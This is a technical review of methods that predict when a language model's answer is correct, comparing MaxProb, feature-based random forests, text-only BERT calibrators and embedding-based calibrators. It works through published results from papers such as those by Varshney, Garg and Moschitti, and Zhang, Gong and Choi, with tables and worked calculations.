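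Suppose a target model is right 80% of the time. A calibrator with no input does best by always outputting 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50. If the best calibrator in V reaches 0.40 from the text and 0.35 from the features, the usable information is 0.10 for the text and 0.15 for the features. The features contain no new information, but they make the information in the text easier to use. This does not violate the data processing inequality, which does not apply to restricted predictors. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that features often carry more usable information than the raw input.

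Running the target model is a computation of this kind. Varshney and colleagues used a calibrator with the same architecture as the target model, so it was probably large enough to compute something close to the target model's probabilities, but it would have had to learn to do so from right-or-wrong labels.

Each label carries at most one bit of information, so the 3,200 labels that Kamath and colleagues used for training carry at most 3,200 bits about how their target model behaves. A random forest does not have to learn that behaviour, because it receives the model's probabilities for each question.

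The argument also fails when the target model samples its answers, as chatbots usually do. The answer and the probabilities of its tokens then depend on a random draw as well as on the input. If a target model answers every question correctly half the time, a question-only calibrator cannot do better than an AUROC of 0.5, while a calibrator that also receives the answer could in principle reach 1.

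### Predicting a success rate

When the target model's answers are sampled, a calibrator that sees only the question can still estimate how often the model will answer it correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called this quantity P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The target models were Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights, and the calibrator was a copy of the target model with an extra output.

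For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and marked them. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the predicted probability of "I know" is 20/30, the observed success rate. Li and colleagues use ten answers per question and train directly on the average, which is equivalent. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that this labelling takes a lot of compute, because a reliable success rate requires several runs of the target model on every question.

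The largest calibrator was well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions, and it separated questions that the target model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. Its predictions also changed with the content of the prompt. It gave the target model an 18% probability of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The probability rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, even though the calibrator was trained on questions without articles.

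A high success rate does not always mean that a model knows the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out to Kadavath and colleagues that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number at random.

It is also unclear how far P(IK) describes a particular model, since it might only measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size that they had trained on different text. They looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

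| | Average P(IK) from A's calibrator | Average P(IK) from B's calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| 650 questions that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 questions that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each calibrator gave higher values to the questions its own model could answer, so it had learned something specific to that model, but the differences are only five to seven percentage points. On questions where the two models disagree, a calibrator that had fully learned its target model's behaviour would give values near 1 in one row and near 0 in the other.

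### Predicting a system's confidence from the question

*Will this Question be Answered?* (Garg and Moschitti, 2021) is the best-known attempt to replace a target model's scores with a prediction from text. Garg and Moschitti, who worked on the Alexa voice assistant at Amazon, wanted to save computation. The answering systems they studied search for documents, split them into passages or sentences, score each one with a transformer, and answer only if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

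A strict threshold wastes a lot of work, because the system has already done the full search and scoring for each question it declines. To get 90% of its answers right, the system for SQuAD had to decline 35.2% of the questions, and the one for ASNQ, a set of Google search queries, had to decline 88.8%.

Garg and Moschitti trained RoBERTa as a filter that reads only the question and predicts how the question-answering system will score its best candidate answer. One version, F, predicts the score M itself and is trained to minimise the squared error (F(q) − M(q, candidates))². The other predicts whether the score will exceed a given threshold and is trained with cross-entropy. Garg and Moschitti expected this to work because complicated questions are harder to answer, and because pretraining gives a transformer some information about which people and things are widely written about.

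Neither version needs training answers marked as right or wrong. The training labels come from the system's own scores, so Garg and Moschitti could use a million unmarked Alexa questions. They needed human marks only for testing.

The table shows the results for the threshold-predicting filter with the smaller systems, at a score threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of given answers that are right, and recall is the share of all questions that get a right answer.

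| Dataset | Training questions | Precision without filter | Recall without filter | Questions filtered out | Recall lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA (Bing queries) | 873 | 87.1% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 0.8 |
| SQuAD | 87,342 | 88.7% | 63.3% | 9.4% | 2.3 |
| ASNQ | 57,242 | 74.6% | 41.1% | 17.8% | 2.9 |
| Alexa questions | 1,000,000 | Not published | Not published | 43.2% | 5.0 |

The filter saved the most where the system declined the most questions, but it achieved only part of the possible saving. The precision and recall for ASNQ imply that the system declined about 45% of questions at this threshold, while the filter removed 17.8%.

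The paper's main result is that filtering cuts computation by about 60% and lowers recall by 3 to 4 points. This result comes from the Alexa questions, using the score-predicting filter and the same threshold for the filter and the system. When Garg and Moschitti tuned the filter's threshold separately, removing 59.8% of the Alexa questions lowered recall by 7.5 points.

Losing a few points of recall can also mean losing a large share of the right answers. On ASNQ with a threshold of 0.9, the filter removed 83.8% of questions and lowered recall by 3.9 points from a starting level of 10.0%, so users lost nearly two in five of the right answers. Amazon did not publish the Alexa system's recall, so outsiders cannot calculate the equivalent loss for that system.

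The filter's mistakes suggest that it relied partly on familiar names. It passed a question about whether Jennifer Lopez had been a cheerleader for the Lakers, which the system then declined to answer. It rejected one about whether Ahsoka Tano appears in *The Mandalorian*, which the system would have answered.

These results show that question text can predict a system's confidence fairly well, but not that it can predict correctness. If the system gives a wrong answer with a score of 0.95, the filter's ideal output is also 0.95. A perfect filter would decline exactly the questions that the system itself declines, so it would save computation but catch no errors that MaxProb misses.

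The real filter raised precision by 1.6 points on ASNQ. The published figures imply that about 58% of the answers it suppressed were correct, compared with 74.6% of all answers. But the suppressed answers may have been those that barely cleared the threshold, in which case the system's own score would have identified them too.

Garg and Moschitti call predicting correctness "a much more difficult task", and their comparison supports this. They trained one RoBERTa filter on confidence and another on right-or-wrong labels. On ASNQ, at a threshold of 0.5, the correctness filter removed 1.0% of the questions and the confidence filter removed 17.8%. At 0.6, the correctness filter removed 22.3% and lost 5.0 points of recall, while the confidence filter removed 29.8% and lost 4.7 points. The test favoured the confidence filter, because Garg and Moschitti set both filters' thresholds to match the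 system's own decisions to answer or decline. On the Alexa data, the correctness filter also had only 2,500 marked questions to train on.

Varshney and colleagues cite this work as the precedent for their full-text calibrator, but they trained theirs to predict whether an answer is correct, and it did worse than MaxProb in nearly every test.

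## Whether the input text alone reveals errors

In a test by Varshney and colleagues, the full-text calibrator ranked answers worse than a random forest in 15 of 18 comparisons, and worse than MaxProb, which uses no calibrator, in 14. How much this counts against full-text calibrators in general depends on why this one failed. It was a small transformer that apparently received only the input text, with no information about what the target model did with it.

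### The experiment

The test used 17 datasets from three tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In duplicate detection, it classifies whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In question answering, it picks a span from a passage. Varshney and colleagues trained a separate BERT-base target model on each of six datasets: SNLI, MNLI and DNLI for inference, QQP and MRPC for duplicates, and SQuAD for question answering.

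They tested each one on familiar data (new examples from its own dataset), unfamiliar data (other ordinary datasets for the same task) and adversarial data designed to make models fail. The adversarial sets for duplicate detection, for example, contain sentence pairs made by scrambling words.

Each target model had three calibrators:

- **Calib C** is a random forest. For question answering it uses essentially the seven features of Kamath and colleagues. For sentence pairs it uses the two sentence lengths, the probability of each label and the predicted label.
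- **Calib R** is a random forest with the same features that learns a number instead of a right-or-wrong label. If the target model's top probability is p, the number is 0.5 + p/2 for a right answer and 0.5 − p/2 for a wrong one.
- **Calib T** is a second BERT-base that reads the input text.

All three were trained on held-out examples from the target model's own dataset, so their training included no unfamiliar or adversarial data. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. It omits Calib R, which scored within one point of Calib C in 17 of the 18 cases.

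| Test data | Target model trained on | MaxProb | Calib C | Calib T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | SQuAD | 6.71 | 6.15 | 14.72 |
| | SNLI | 2.78 | 2.57 | 7.02 |
| | MNLI | 5.47 | 5.16 | 13.51 |
| | DNLI | 7.36 | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| | QQP | 2.00 | 2.04 | 4.21 |
| | MRPC | 6.13 | 6.17 | 13.35 |
| Unfamiliar | SQuAD | 46.73 | 45.93 | 60.31 |
| | SNLI | 23.34 | 22.47 | 34.74 |
| | MNLI | 16.48 | 14.16 | 26.12 |
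| | DNLI | 53.59 | 52.35 | 53.58 |
| | QQP | 31.72 | 31.09 | 38.25 |
| | MRPC | 40.46 | 39.82 | 39.75 |
| Adversarial | SQuAD | 33.69 | 33.27 | 47.87 |
| | SNLI | 32.40 | 33.00 | 40.68 |
| | MNLI | 28.39 | 29.57 | 35.79 |
| | DNLI | 51.85 | 52.91 | 58.13 |
| | QQP | 60.90 | 61.22 | 60.25 |
| | MRPC | 63.88 | 64.99 | 64.22 |

On familiar data, Calib T had more than twice the area of MaxProb for five of the six target models. The exception was DNLI, a set of sentence pairs from dialogues, where Calib T had the lower (better) area, 5.46 against 7.36. Calib C did better still, at 3.88, which Varshney and colleagues attribute to the forest receiving the predicted label. The DNLI model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence implied the other, 91% when it predicted a contradiction and only 76% when it predicted neither, so the forest can lower its confidence when the prediction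 is "neither". Calib T does not appear to receive the label, but it may have learned part of this pattern from the wording of the pairs.

Calib T's other three wins over MaxProb mean little. On unfamiliar data after DNLI training, it won by only 0.01. On adversarial data after QQP training, its area of 60.25 was the lowest of the seven methods tested, but this means that about 60% of the answers shown to users were wrong, averaged over all thresholds, while tossing a coin would get only half wrong. On unfamiliar data after MRPC training, neither method seems to have beaten a random ranking.

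### Comparison with a random ranking

The areas alone don't show whether Calib T learned anything. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, show this with two invented confidence scores for two different models. Both scores have an area of about 0.86 under a precision–recall curve, where higher is better. A random score would get 0.64 for the first model and 0.91 for the second, so the first score is useful and the second is worse than guessing.

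Ranking answers at random gives an expected area under the risk–coverage curve equal to the target model's error rate. Varshney and colleagues do not list error rates, but some can be estimated from other figures. For question answering, Kamath and colleagues trained the same architecture on SQuAD, and it got 19.05% of SQuAD questions wrong. Its error rates on the five other datasets average 61.1%.

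For three of the other tests, the error rate can be calculated from a companion paper, in which Varshney and colleagues report each change in area as a percentage of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking. On SNLI, Calib T raised the area by 4.24 points, or 181.2% of the gap. The gap is therefore 2.34 points, and a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.44. The target model's error rate is then about 9.2%, by the formula for the minimum area.

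The next table uses these estimates. Its last three columns show each method's improvement over a random ranking as a share of the improvement a perfect ranking would give.

| Target model and test data | Random ranking (estimate) | Perfect ranking (estimate) | MaxProb | Calib C | Calib T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD model on SQuAD | 19.1 | 1.9 | 72% | 75% | 25% |
| SNLI model on SNLI | 9.2 | 0.4 | 73% | 76% | 25% |
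| MRPC model on MRPC | 15.6 | 1.3 | 66% | 66% | 16% |
| SQuAD model on five other datasets | 61.1 | 26.1 | 41% | 43% | 2% |
| MRPC model on QQP | 37.9 | 8.3 | Worse than random | Worse than random | Worse than random |

On familiar data, the input text contained usable information about errors, but Calib T's improvement was only a quarter to a third of MaxProb's. On unfamiliar question-answering data, Calib T's improvement was only 2%, which is too small to trust because it would vanish if Varshney and colleagues' model had an error rate of 60.3% instead of 61.1%.

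It is also unclear which datasets the question-answering averages include. Varshney and colleagues name SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets, which with seven for inference and four for duplicate detection make up the 17. None of the six is adversarial, yet they report an adversarial average for question answering. They may have used an unnamed extra dataset or moved some of the five into the adversarial group. If they moved some, the unfamiliar average covers fewer datasets and the random ranking would score differently. Without SearchQA, the hardest of the five, it would score 55.9, and Calib T's 60.31 would be worse than random. Without TriviaQA, the easiest, it would score 63.5. In the preprint, they promise to release the code, which could settle the matter, but they give no address for it, and the published version omits the promise. The figures for familiar SQuAD questions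 are not affected.

In the companion paper's breakdown of the inference results, Calib T widened the gap to a perfect ranking by 181% on SNLI, by about 129% on MNLI and by 69% on average on a stress test of altered sentence pairs. The smallest relative increase (49%) was on the part of the stress test where MaxProb was weakest, with an area of 47.87. A calibrator with little skill would be expected to produce this pattern, because replacing a ranking with a nearly random one does more harm when the original ranking is good.

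### Whether right and wrong inputs look alike

Varshney and colleagues suggest that Calib T failed because the embeddings of inputs that the target model gets right and wrong "usually do not differ significantly". An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text. The paper reports no measurements of the embeddings to support this hypothesis.

The hypothesis is doubtful as a complete explanation, because training a transformer changes its embeddings. Even if the inputs a model gets right start out close to those it gets wrong, training can move them apart, provided there is a learnable difference between them and enough examples. Calib T beat a random ranking on familiar data, so it must have learned some difference.

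Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *No Answer Needed*. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, which they did not adjust further. They trained logistic regressions and boosted trees to predict from these numbers whether a language model would answer correctly. The test covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and used tens of thousands of trivia questions.

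On new trivia questions, the logistic regression slightly outperformed a calibrator based on the target model's own activations. A linear rule can therefore use differences between the embeddings of questions that a model gets right and those it gets wrong.

The advantage disappeared on other kinds of question. The activation-based calibrator, also trained only on trivia, beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 AUROC points on the birth years of notable people, 5 to 18 on the countries of cities and 4 to 15 on Olympic medals. The alternatives included asking the target model to state its own confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text-based calibrators probably relied on accidental patterns in the trivia questions. Their activation-based calibrator also works from the question alone, since they record the activations before the model writes anything, but it uses the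 target model's processing of the question.

Trivia may also suit a text-based calibrator better than the tasks in the 2022 test. These language models answered from memory, without a passage, so the subject of a question is a good clue to whether their answers were correct. When a model compares two sentences or looks for an answer in a passage, success depends more on how the two texts relate. A calibrator has to work out that relation, which is most of the target model's task.

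Gu and Hopkins tested another way of using embeddings, called TrustScore, with BERT-base as the target model. TrustScore compares an input's embedding with those of labelled training examples. Confidence is high if the input is close to examples with the predicted label and far from examples with other labels. On the two datasets they plot, TrustScore beat a random ranking, but it was the only method they thought the plots might justify ruling out. TrustScore uses the predicted label and does not learn from past errors, so it is only a rough parallel to Calib T. The results are still similar in that the embeddings contain some information about errors, but less than the model's own probability does.

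The evidence fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the inputs a model gets right differ from those it gets wrong, but often in ways that are hard to learn or that hold for only one dataset. SQuAD has patterns of this kind. Garg and Moschitti cite earlier findings that 35% of its questions can be answered from only their first four tokens, and that for 76% the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. A calibrator trained on SQuAD could learn to lower its confidence when a question breaks these patterns. That would help on SQuAD but might be useless elsewhere, which would explain the drop from 25% to 2% in the table of estimates. No one has tested this explanation on Calib T.

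### Tasks with only two possible answers

Duplicate detection presents a further obstacle because it has only two labels. Ye and Durrett point out that predicting whether the target model is correct on a two-label task is equivalent to doing the task.

On a task with two labels, any calibrator that predicts whether each answer is right or wrong can also correct the target model's answers. The corrected system keeps the model's answer when the calibrator predicts "right" and switches to the other label when it predicts "wrong". The final answer is correct exactly when the calibrator's prediction is correct, so the corrected system is as accurate as the calibrator.

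By the estimate above, the MRPC target model is right about 84.4% of the time. A calibrator that always predicts "right" therefore has an accuracy of 84.4%, and one that reached 87% would turn the target model into an 87% accurate classifier. To beat the 84.4% baseline, Calib T would have to outperform the target model, and there was little reason to expect this because both had the same architecture and read the same text.

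The argument shows that individual errors are hard to pick out from the text, but it doesn't rule out a useful ranking. A calibrator can rank answers well without ever predicting that one is wrong. With two labels, for example, MaxProb is never below 0.5, so it never rates an answer as more likely wrong than right, yet it covered 66% of the distance to a perfect ranking on MRPC. A text-based calibrator could similarly give hard pairs 0.6 and easy pairs 0.95.

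Having only two labels also cannot be the main reason for Calib T's poor results, because duplicate detection should then have been the worst case. On familiar data, Calib T's area was 2.1 to 2.2 times MaxProb's for the two duplicate-detection models, 2.2 times for SQuAD, which has many possible answers, and 2.5 times for SNLI and MNLI, which have three labels.

A target model that is often wrong is easy to outperform. Ye and Durrett applied a model trained on MNLI to two other tasks, and it was right about half the time on QNLI and 57% of the time on MRPC. They also trained RoBERTa directly on each task with 500 examples, the same number they gave their calibrators, and it was right 81.2% of the time on QNLI and 79.8% on MRPC. Because both tasks have only two labels, checking whether the target model agrees with RoBERTa would predict the target model's errors with the same accuracy. Their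 feature-based calibrator with LIME reached only about 75% and 74%. But a developer who had the RoBERTa model would use it to answer instead.

This does not carry over to harder tasks. When Ye and Durrett trained RoBERTa from scratch on 500 TriviaQA questions, its answers had an F1 score of 34.8, compared with 62.1 for the target model. A network that has to learn reading comprehension from 500 examples cannot reliably predict when a model trained on all of SQuAD is wrong.

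### Why the test may understate what text can do

Calib T had few errors to learn from, because the SNLI model got only about 92 of every 1,000 held-out examples wrong, by the estimate above. A calibrator that gives every input a confidence of 0.908 already has a low cross-entropy loss (0.31, compared with 0.69 for always giving 0.5), but it cannot rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. To do better, it has to learn what the few errors have in common. Varshney and colleagues do not report how many held-out examples they used or whether they gave errors extra weight in training.

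Calib T also lacked information that Calib C had. Varshney and colleagues describe it only as using "the entire input text", which suggests that it did not receive the target model's prediction. If so, it had to predict both the target model's answer and whether that answer was right.

It would be fairer to compare Calib T with a forest that also lacks the probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues removed the probabilities from their forest, it also fell well behind MaxProb. The 2022 test included neither such a forest nor a transformer that received both the text and the probabilities, so it cannot separate the effect of reading text from the effect of missing the target model's scores. Text embeddings did improve several later calibrators that also used other information.

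BERT-base is also small by current standards, and Varshney and colleagues tried no other architecture. A larger calibrator that outperforms the target model on the task would not face the same obstacle.

Random variation is a lesser concern. Varshney and colleagues report one figure per method and setting, with no measure of spread, and Gu and Hopkins found that training runs that differed only in random seed gave considerably different results. Gaps of a few tenths of a point in the first table are therefore unreliable. But chance is unlikely to explain why Calib T's area was more than double MaxProb's for five target models.

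### Whether MaxProb is enough

Varshney and colleagues found that no method they tested, including Calib T, consistently beat MaxProb by a considerable margin across familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial data.

Calib C had a lower area than MaxProb in four of the six familiar tests and in all six unfamiliar ones, but in only one of the six adversarial ones. Most of its gains were below one point. Test-time dropout, with 30 runs per input, improved on MaxProb in all six familiar tests, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but did worse in five of the six adversarial ones. Varshney and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the target model on softened labels to make it less overconfident. It gave the lowest adversarial area after SNLI training (31.70) but raised the area after DNLI training from 51.85 to 53.67.

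This makes a reasonable case for using MaxProb alone. MaxProb needs no labeled examples, second model or extra runs, and a developer who cannot predict what users will ask has no guarantee that a more elaborate method will help.

But a developer with one task only needs a method that beats MaxProb on that task, and some of the individual gains were large. Calib C nearly halved the area on familiar DNLI data, from 7.36 to 3.88, and test-time dropout cut the area on unfamiliar data after QQP training from 31.72 to 23.61. A developer could find gains like these by testing on a few hundred labeled examples.

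The experiment also left out the setting where feature-based calibrators have done best, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar data. Varshney and colleagues scored the two kinds of data separately and trained every calibrator on familiar data only. Kamath and colleagues reported clear gains with the mixture but almost none without it.

Gu and Hopkins viewed the alternatives to MaxProb somewhat more favourably. They compared methods on six text-classification tasks, tuned each method's settings and repeated every experiment ten times. MaxProb was a strong baseline, but test-time dropout was significantly better on several tasks. They did not test a calibrator trained on marked errors, so their results do not show how Calib C or Calib T would perform. The results do suggest that MaxProb does not use all of the target model's information about its own errors, at least for a developer who can run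 the model 30 times per question.

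## Combining the text with the model's own scores

A calibrator that does worse than MaxProb when it uses only the text might still do better than MaxProb when combined with the model's scores. This depends on whether the text helps detect errors that can't be detected from the scores. *Knowing When to Answer* (Tran, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this improvement in a study of questions about videos with sound.

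The error of a confidence score on one answer is the score minus the label t (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Let M be the average squared error of MaxProb, R the average squared error of a second calibrator, and X the average product of their errors. If X is smaller than both M and R, some weighted average of the two scores has a lower squared error than either. The best weight for MaxProb is

w = (R − X) / (M + R − 2X).

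Suppose M = 0.20 and R = 0.22, so the second calibrator is worse than MaxProb. If X = 0.17, the best weight on MaxProb is 0.625, and the combined score has a squared error of 0.189, lower than that of either score alone. If X = 0.20, the best weight on MaxProb is 1, so the second calibrator adds nothing. A lower squared error usually means a better ranking, but not always.

The BERT calibrator that lost to MaxProb could therefore still have been useful alongside it.

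### Adding an embedding to 17 features

Zhang, Gong and Choi tested a combination of this kind. Their target model was a BERT model trained on SQuAD, and their calibrator was a set of boosted decision trees. When the target model reads a question q and a passage c, its final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each of the n tokens. They averaged these vectors:

φ(q, c) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

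The result is an embedding of the whole input, with 768 numbers however long the passage is.

The trees received the embedding, a list of 17 features, or both. The features were the seven that Kamath and colleagues used, plus five averages and five variances from test-time dropout. Zhang, Gong and Choi took 4,000 questions each from SQuAD and HotpotQA, then trained the calibrator on 3,200 of the 8,000 and tested it on 4,000. They also tested it on the four other datasets in their collection, then repeated the experiment with Natural Questions in place of HotpotQA.

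The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The paper describes this score as the area under a risk–coverage graph, but higher values are better in its results, so it is presumably ordinary AUROC.

| Calibrator's inputs | SQuAD + HotpotQA | Tested on other datasets | SQuAD + Natural Questions | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 58.0 | 56.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| 17 features | 62.3 | 60.7 | 75.5 | 69.2 |
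| Embedding | 66.8 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 69.4 |
| Both | 68.5 | 66.9 | 77.0 | 70.4 |
| Both, plus an embedding of the paraphrased passage | 70.3 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 72.1 |

In the HotpotQA experiment, adding the embedding to the 17 features raised AUROC by 6.2 points on both familiar and other datasets. In the Natural Questions experiment, it raised AUROC by only 1.5 points on familiar datasets and 1.2 points on others. On the other datasets in that experiment, the embedding alone scored 69.4 and the features alone scored 69.2, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

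The HotpotQA gains may look large partly because the baseline was weak. MaxProb scored 56.5 on the other datasets in the HotpotQA experiment and 66.7 on those in the Natural Questions experiment, although the two groups share three of their four datasets. Zhang, Gong and Choi do not explain the gap. Measured by coverage at 80% accuracy, however, the gain was larger in the Natural Questions experiment. Adding the embedding raised coverage from 53.4% to 59.1% on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and from 40.9% to 43.3% on SQuAD and HotpotQA.

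The method in the last row of the table paraphrases the passage by machine-translating it into another language and back. The calibrator then receives the target model's embedding of the paraphrase as well as the original embedding. This raised AUROC by 1.7 to 2.4 points. A paraphrase contains no new facts about the question, so the gain probably comes from showing the calibrator how the target model processes a second wording.

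Paraphrasing the question instead was less reliable. It helped on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, but lowered AUROC from 68.5 to 67.9 on SQuAD and HotpotQA. In a manual check of 100 paraphrased questions, 71 kept their meaning, 12 changed it and 17 were unclear.

### Misleading passages and unanswerable questions

Zhang, Gong and Choi ran two harder tests, one on SQuAD-Adv, which contains misleading extra sentences, and one on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer. For each test, they trained one calibrator on questions from the test dataset and another on 6,000 questions from six ordinary datasets.

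| Test data | Calibrator trained on | 17 features | Embedding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | SQuAD-Adv | 53.7 | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| SQuAD-Adv | Six ordinary datasets | 52.2 | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 61.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Six ordinary datasets | 56.5 | 57.4 | 58.3 |

The largest gain, 9.8 points, came from training on SQuAD-Adv, probably because the calibrator could learn how misleading sentences appear in the embedding. A calibrator trained on ordinary questions, without examples of these sentences, gained only 2.1 points.

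Jin and Wang (2022), in *Using calibrator to improve robustness in Machine Reading Comprehension*, found a similar pattern on a related task. Their boosted trees chose among a target model's top ten answers instead of estimating confidence in one. On passages with misleading sentences, the target model's first choice was the best of the ten 55.7% of the time. Trees trained only on ordinary questions did about as well, whether they used the model's scores or its internal vectors. With 2,000 misleading-sentence questions added to the training data, the best set of score features reached 61.9%, the best set of vectors 63.8%, and a combination 67.3%.

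In both studies, the vectors helped most when the calibrator's training data contained the same kind of difficulty as the test data.

### Questions without a supplied passage

The embedding also helped when the target model had to retrieve its own evidence or answer without any. Zhang, Gong and Choi used two target models trained on Natural Questions. One retrieved Wikipedia passages and selected a span as its answer, and was right 41.0% of the time. The other, T5-small, generated an answer from the question alone and was right 25.5% of the time.

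For the retrieval system, adding embeddings to its normalised scores raised AUROC from 74.5 to 78.7. These included an embedding of the first and last tokens of the chosen answer, so the gain does not come from the question and passage alone. The T5-small calibrator received only the probability of the generated answer and an embedding of the question. Adding the embedding raised AUROC from 86.6 to 92.9, which is good evidence that a question's text can add useful information to the model's own score.

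The practical gains were smaller, with coverage at 80% accuracy rising from 28.9% to 30.5% for the retrieval system and from 10.4% to 11.3% for T5-small. Zhang, Gong and Choi also appear to have trained these calibrators on questions from the target models' own training data, and a model's errors on those questions are a poor guide to its errors on new ones.

### Why an embedding might succeed where a BERT calibrator failed

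Three differences could explain why text helped here but did badly in the separately trained BERT calibrator. Here, the embedding comes from the target model itself, the classifier that takes it as input is small, and the training data mixes datasets. Zhang, Gong and Choi tested only the first difference, and only partly.

For that test, they replaced the target model's embedding with the summary vector from a BERT that had not been trained to answer questions. AUROC fell by only 1.5 to 2.3 points. The BERT vector still beat MaxProb in all four comparisons, but it beat the 17 features only in the HotpotQA experiment, not in the Natural Questions one. The target model's processing therefore seems to explain only a small part of the embedding's success. The test is imperfect because it also replaced an average over all tokens with a single token's vector.

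*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on three open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It used logistic regressions to predict a model's correctness from either its own vectors for the question or another model's. On full test sets, a model's own vectors usually had little or no advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a calibrator that predicted the other model's success would usually be right about the target model too.

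When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own vectors had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. This suggests that the vectors hold some information about what a particular model remembers, but are useful mostly because they indicate how hard a question is for any model.

The source of the vectors may matter more for other predictions. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a passage contains the answer to a question, rather than whether a model will answer correctly. On SQuAD 2.0, simple classifiers using word frequencies or word counts were close to guessing, with 51% to 54% accuracy averaged over the two classes. A logistic regression on the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-7B reached 89%.

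They also combined the vectors with an output score derived from the probability that the model gave to a standard refusal. For Qwen on SQuAD 2.0, squared error was 0.097 with the output score alone, 0.088 with the vectors alone and 0.085 with both. Adding the vectors to the output score therefore reduced the error by 0.012, while adding the score to the vectors reduced it by only 0.003.

A calibrator that leaves the embedding fixed has far fewer parameters to fit to 3,200 labels than one that fine-tunes all of BERT's weights. When Zhang, Gong and Choi replaced the trees with logistic regression or a nearest-neighbour method, AUROC fell by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. All three classifiers are small, though, and the researchers did not fine-tune a whole transformer on the same labels, so it is unknown whether one would have overfitted.

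### Recognising the dataset

The third possibility is that the calibrator learned which dataset each question came from. When Zhang, Gong and Choi plotted their embeddings, SQuAD and HotpotQA were almost linearly separable, while right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart.

Recognising the dataset can produce a high AUROC without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of SQuAD and Natural Questions items, and the target model has the accuracies that Kamath and colleagues found, 81% and 43%. A calibrator gives 0.81 to every SQuAD question and 0.43 to every other question. The pairs of one right and one wrong answer then divide as follows:

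| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Share of pairs | Calibrator's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | 49% | Correct |
| Natural Questions | SQuAD | 9% | Incorrect |
| The same dataset | The same dataset | 42% | Tied |

Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. Kamath and colleagues' model answered between 40% and 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and the same calculation for SQuAD and HotpotQA gives 0.68 to 0.71. Zhang, Gong and Choi's combined calibrator scored about the same on that mixture (0.685). Its score is therefore no evidence that it did more than recognise datasets, though this doesn't prove that it did only that, because their target model's accuracies may differ.

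*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns about this problem and treats pooled AUROC as unreliable. When datasets differ in difficulty, a method can have the higher AUROC on every dataset and still have the lower pooled AUROC. Reporting AUROC for each dataset would avoid this, but Zhang, Gong and Choi give only one figure for each mixture.

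The calibrator's ability to identify the dataset cannot explain all of their results, because the embedding also helped in tests that used a single dataset. It added 2.7 points on SQuAD 2.0, 9.8 on SQuAD-Adv and 6.3 for T5-small on Natural Questions. The calibrator may still have distinguished easier kinds of question from harder ones within these datasets, but that is a legitimate way to predict errors as long as users ask similar questions.

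### When embeddings make a calibrator worse

In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested directly whether embeddings let a calibrator memorise its training tasks. They studied language models that classify a new input after receiving a few labelled examples in the prompt. Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a transformer with 0.61 million weights, but it counts as feature-based because its input is numbers instead of text.

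CalibFormer processes the examples in order. For each one, it receives the language model's two highest label probabilities and three numbers about the previous example: whether the model classified it correctly, the probability the model gave to its true label, and the squared error of that probability. Its confidence estimate for the new answer can therefore take into account how well the model is doing on the current task.

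Dhar and colleagues trained the calibrator on ten tasks and three language models, then tested it on eight new tasks with other models. In one variant, they added a 128-number embedding of each input from a separate embedding model. In another, they shuffled the 128 numbers during training, using the same order for every input in a prompt and a new order for each prompt. Similar inputs in a prompt still had similar embeddings, but no position in the embedding had a fixed meaning across prompts, so the calibrator could not learn to associate a particular pattern with a particular task.

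The results are averages over three language models. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted label probabilities, and lower is better for both measures.

| Calibrator | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.12% | 0.4320 |
| CalibFormer, five features | 5.41% | 0.3807 |
| With embeddings | 8.46% | 0.3941 |
| With shuffled embeddings | 5.70% | 0.3816 |

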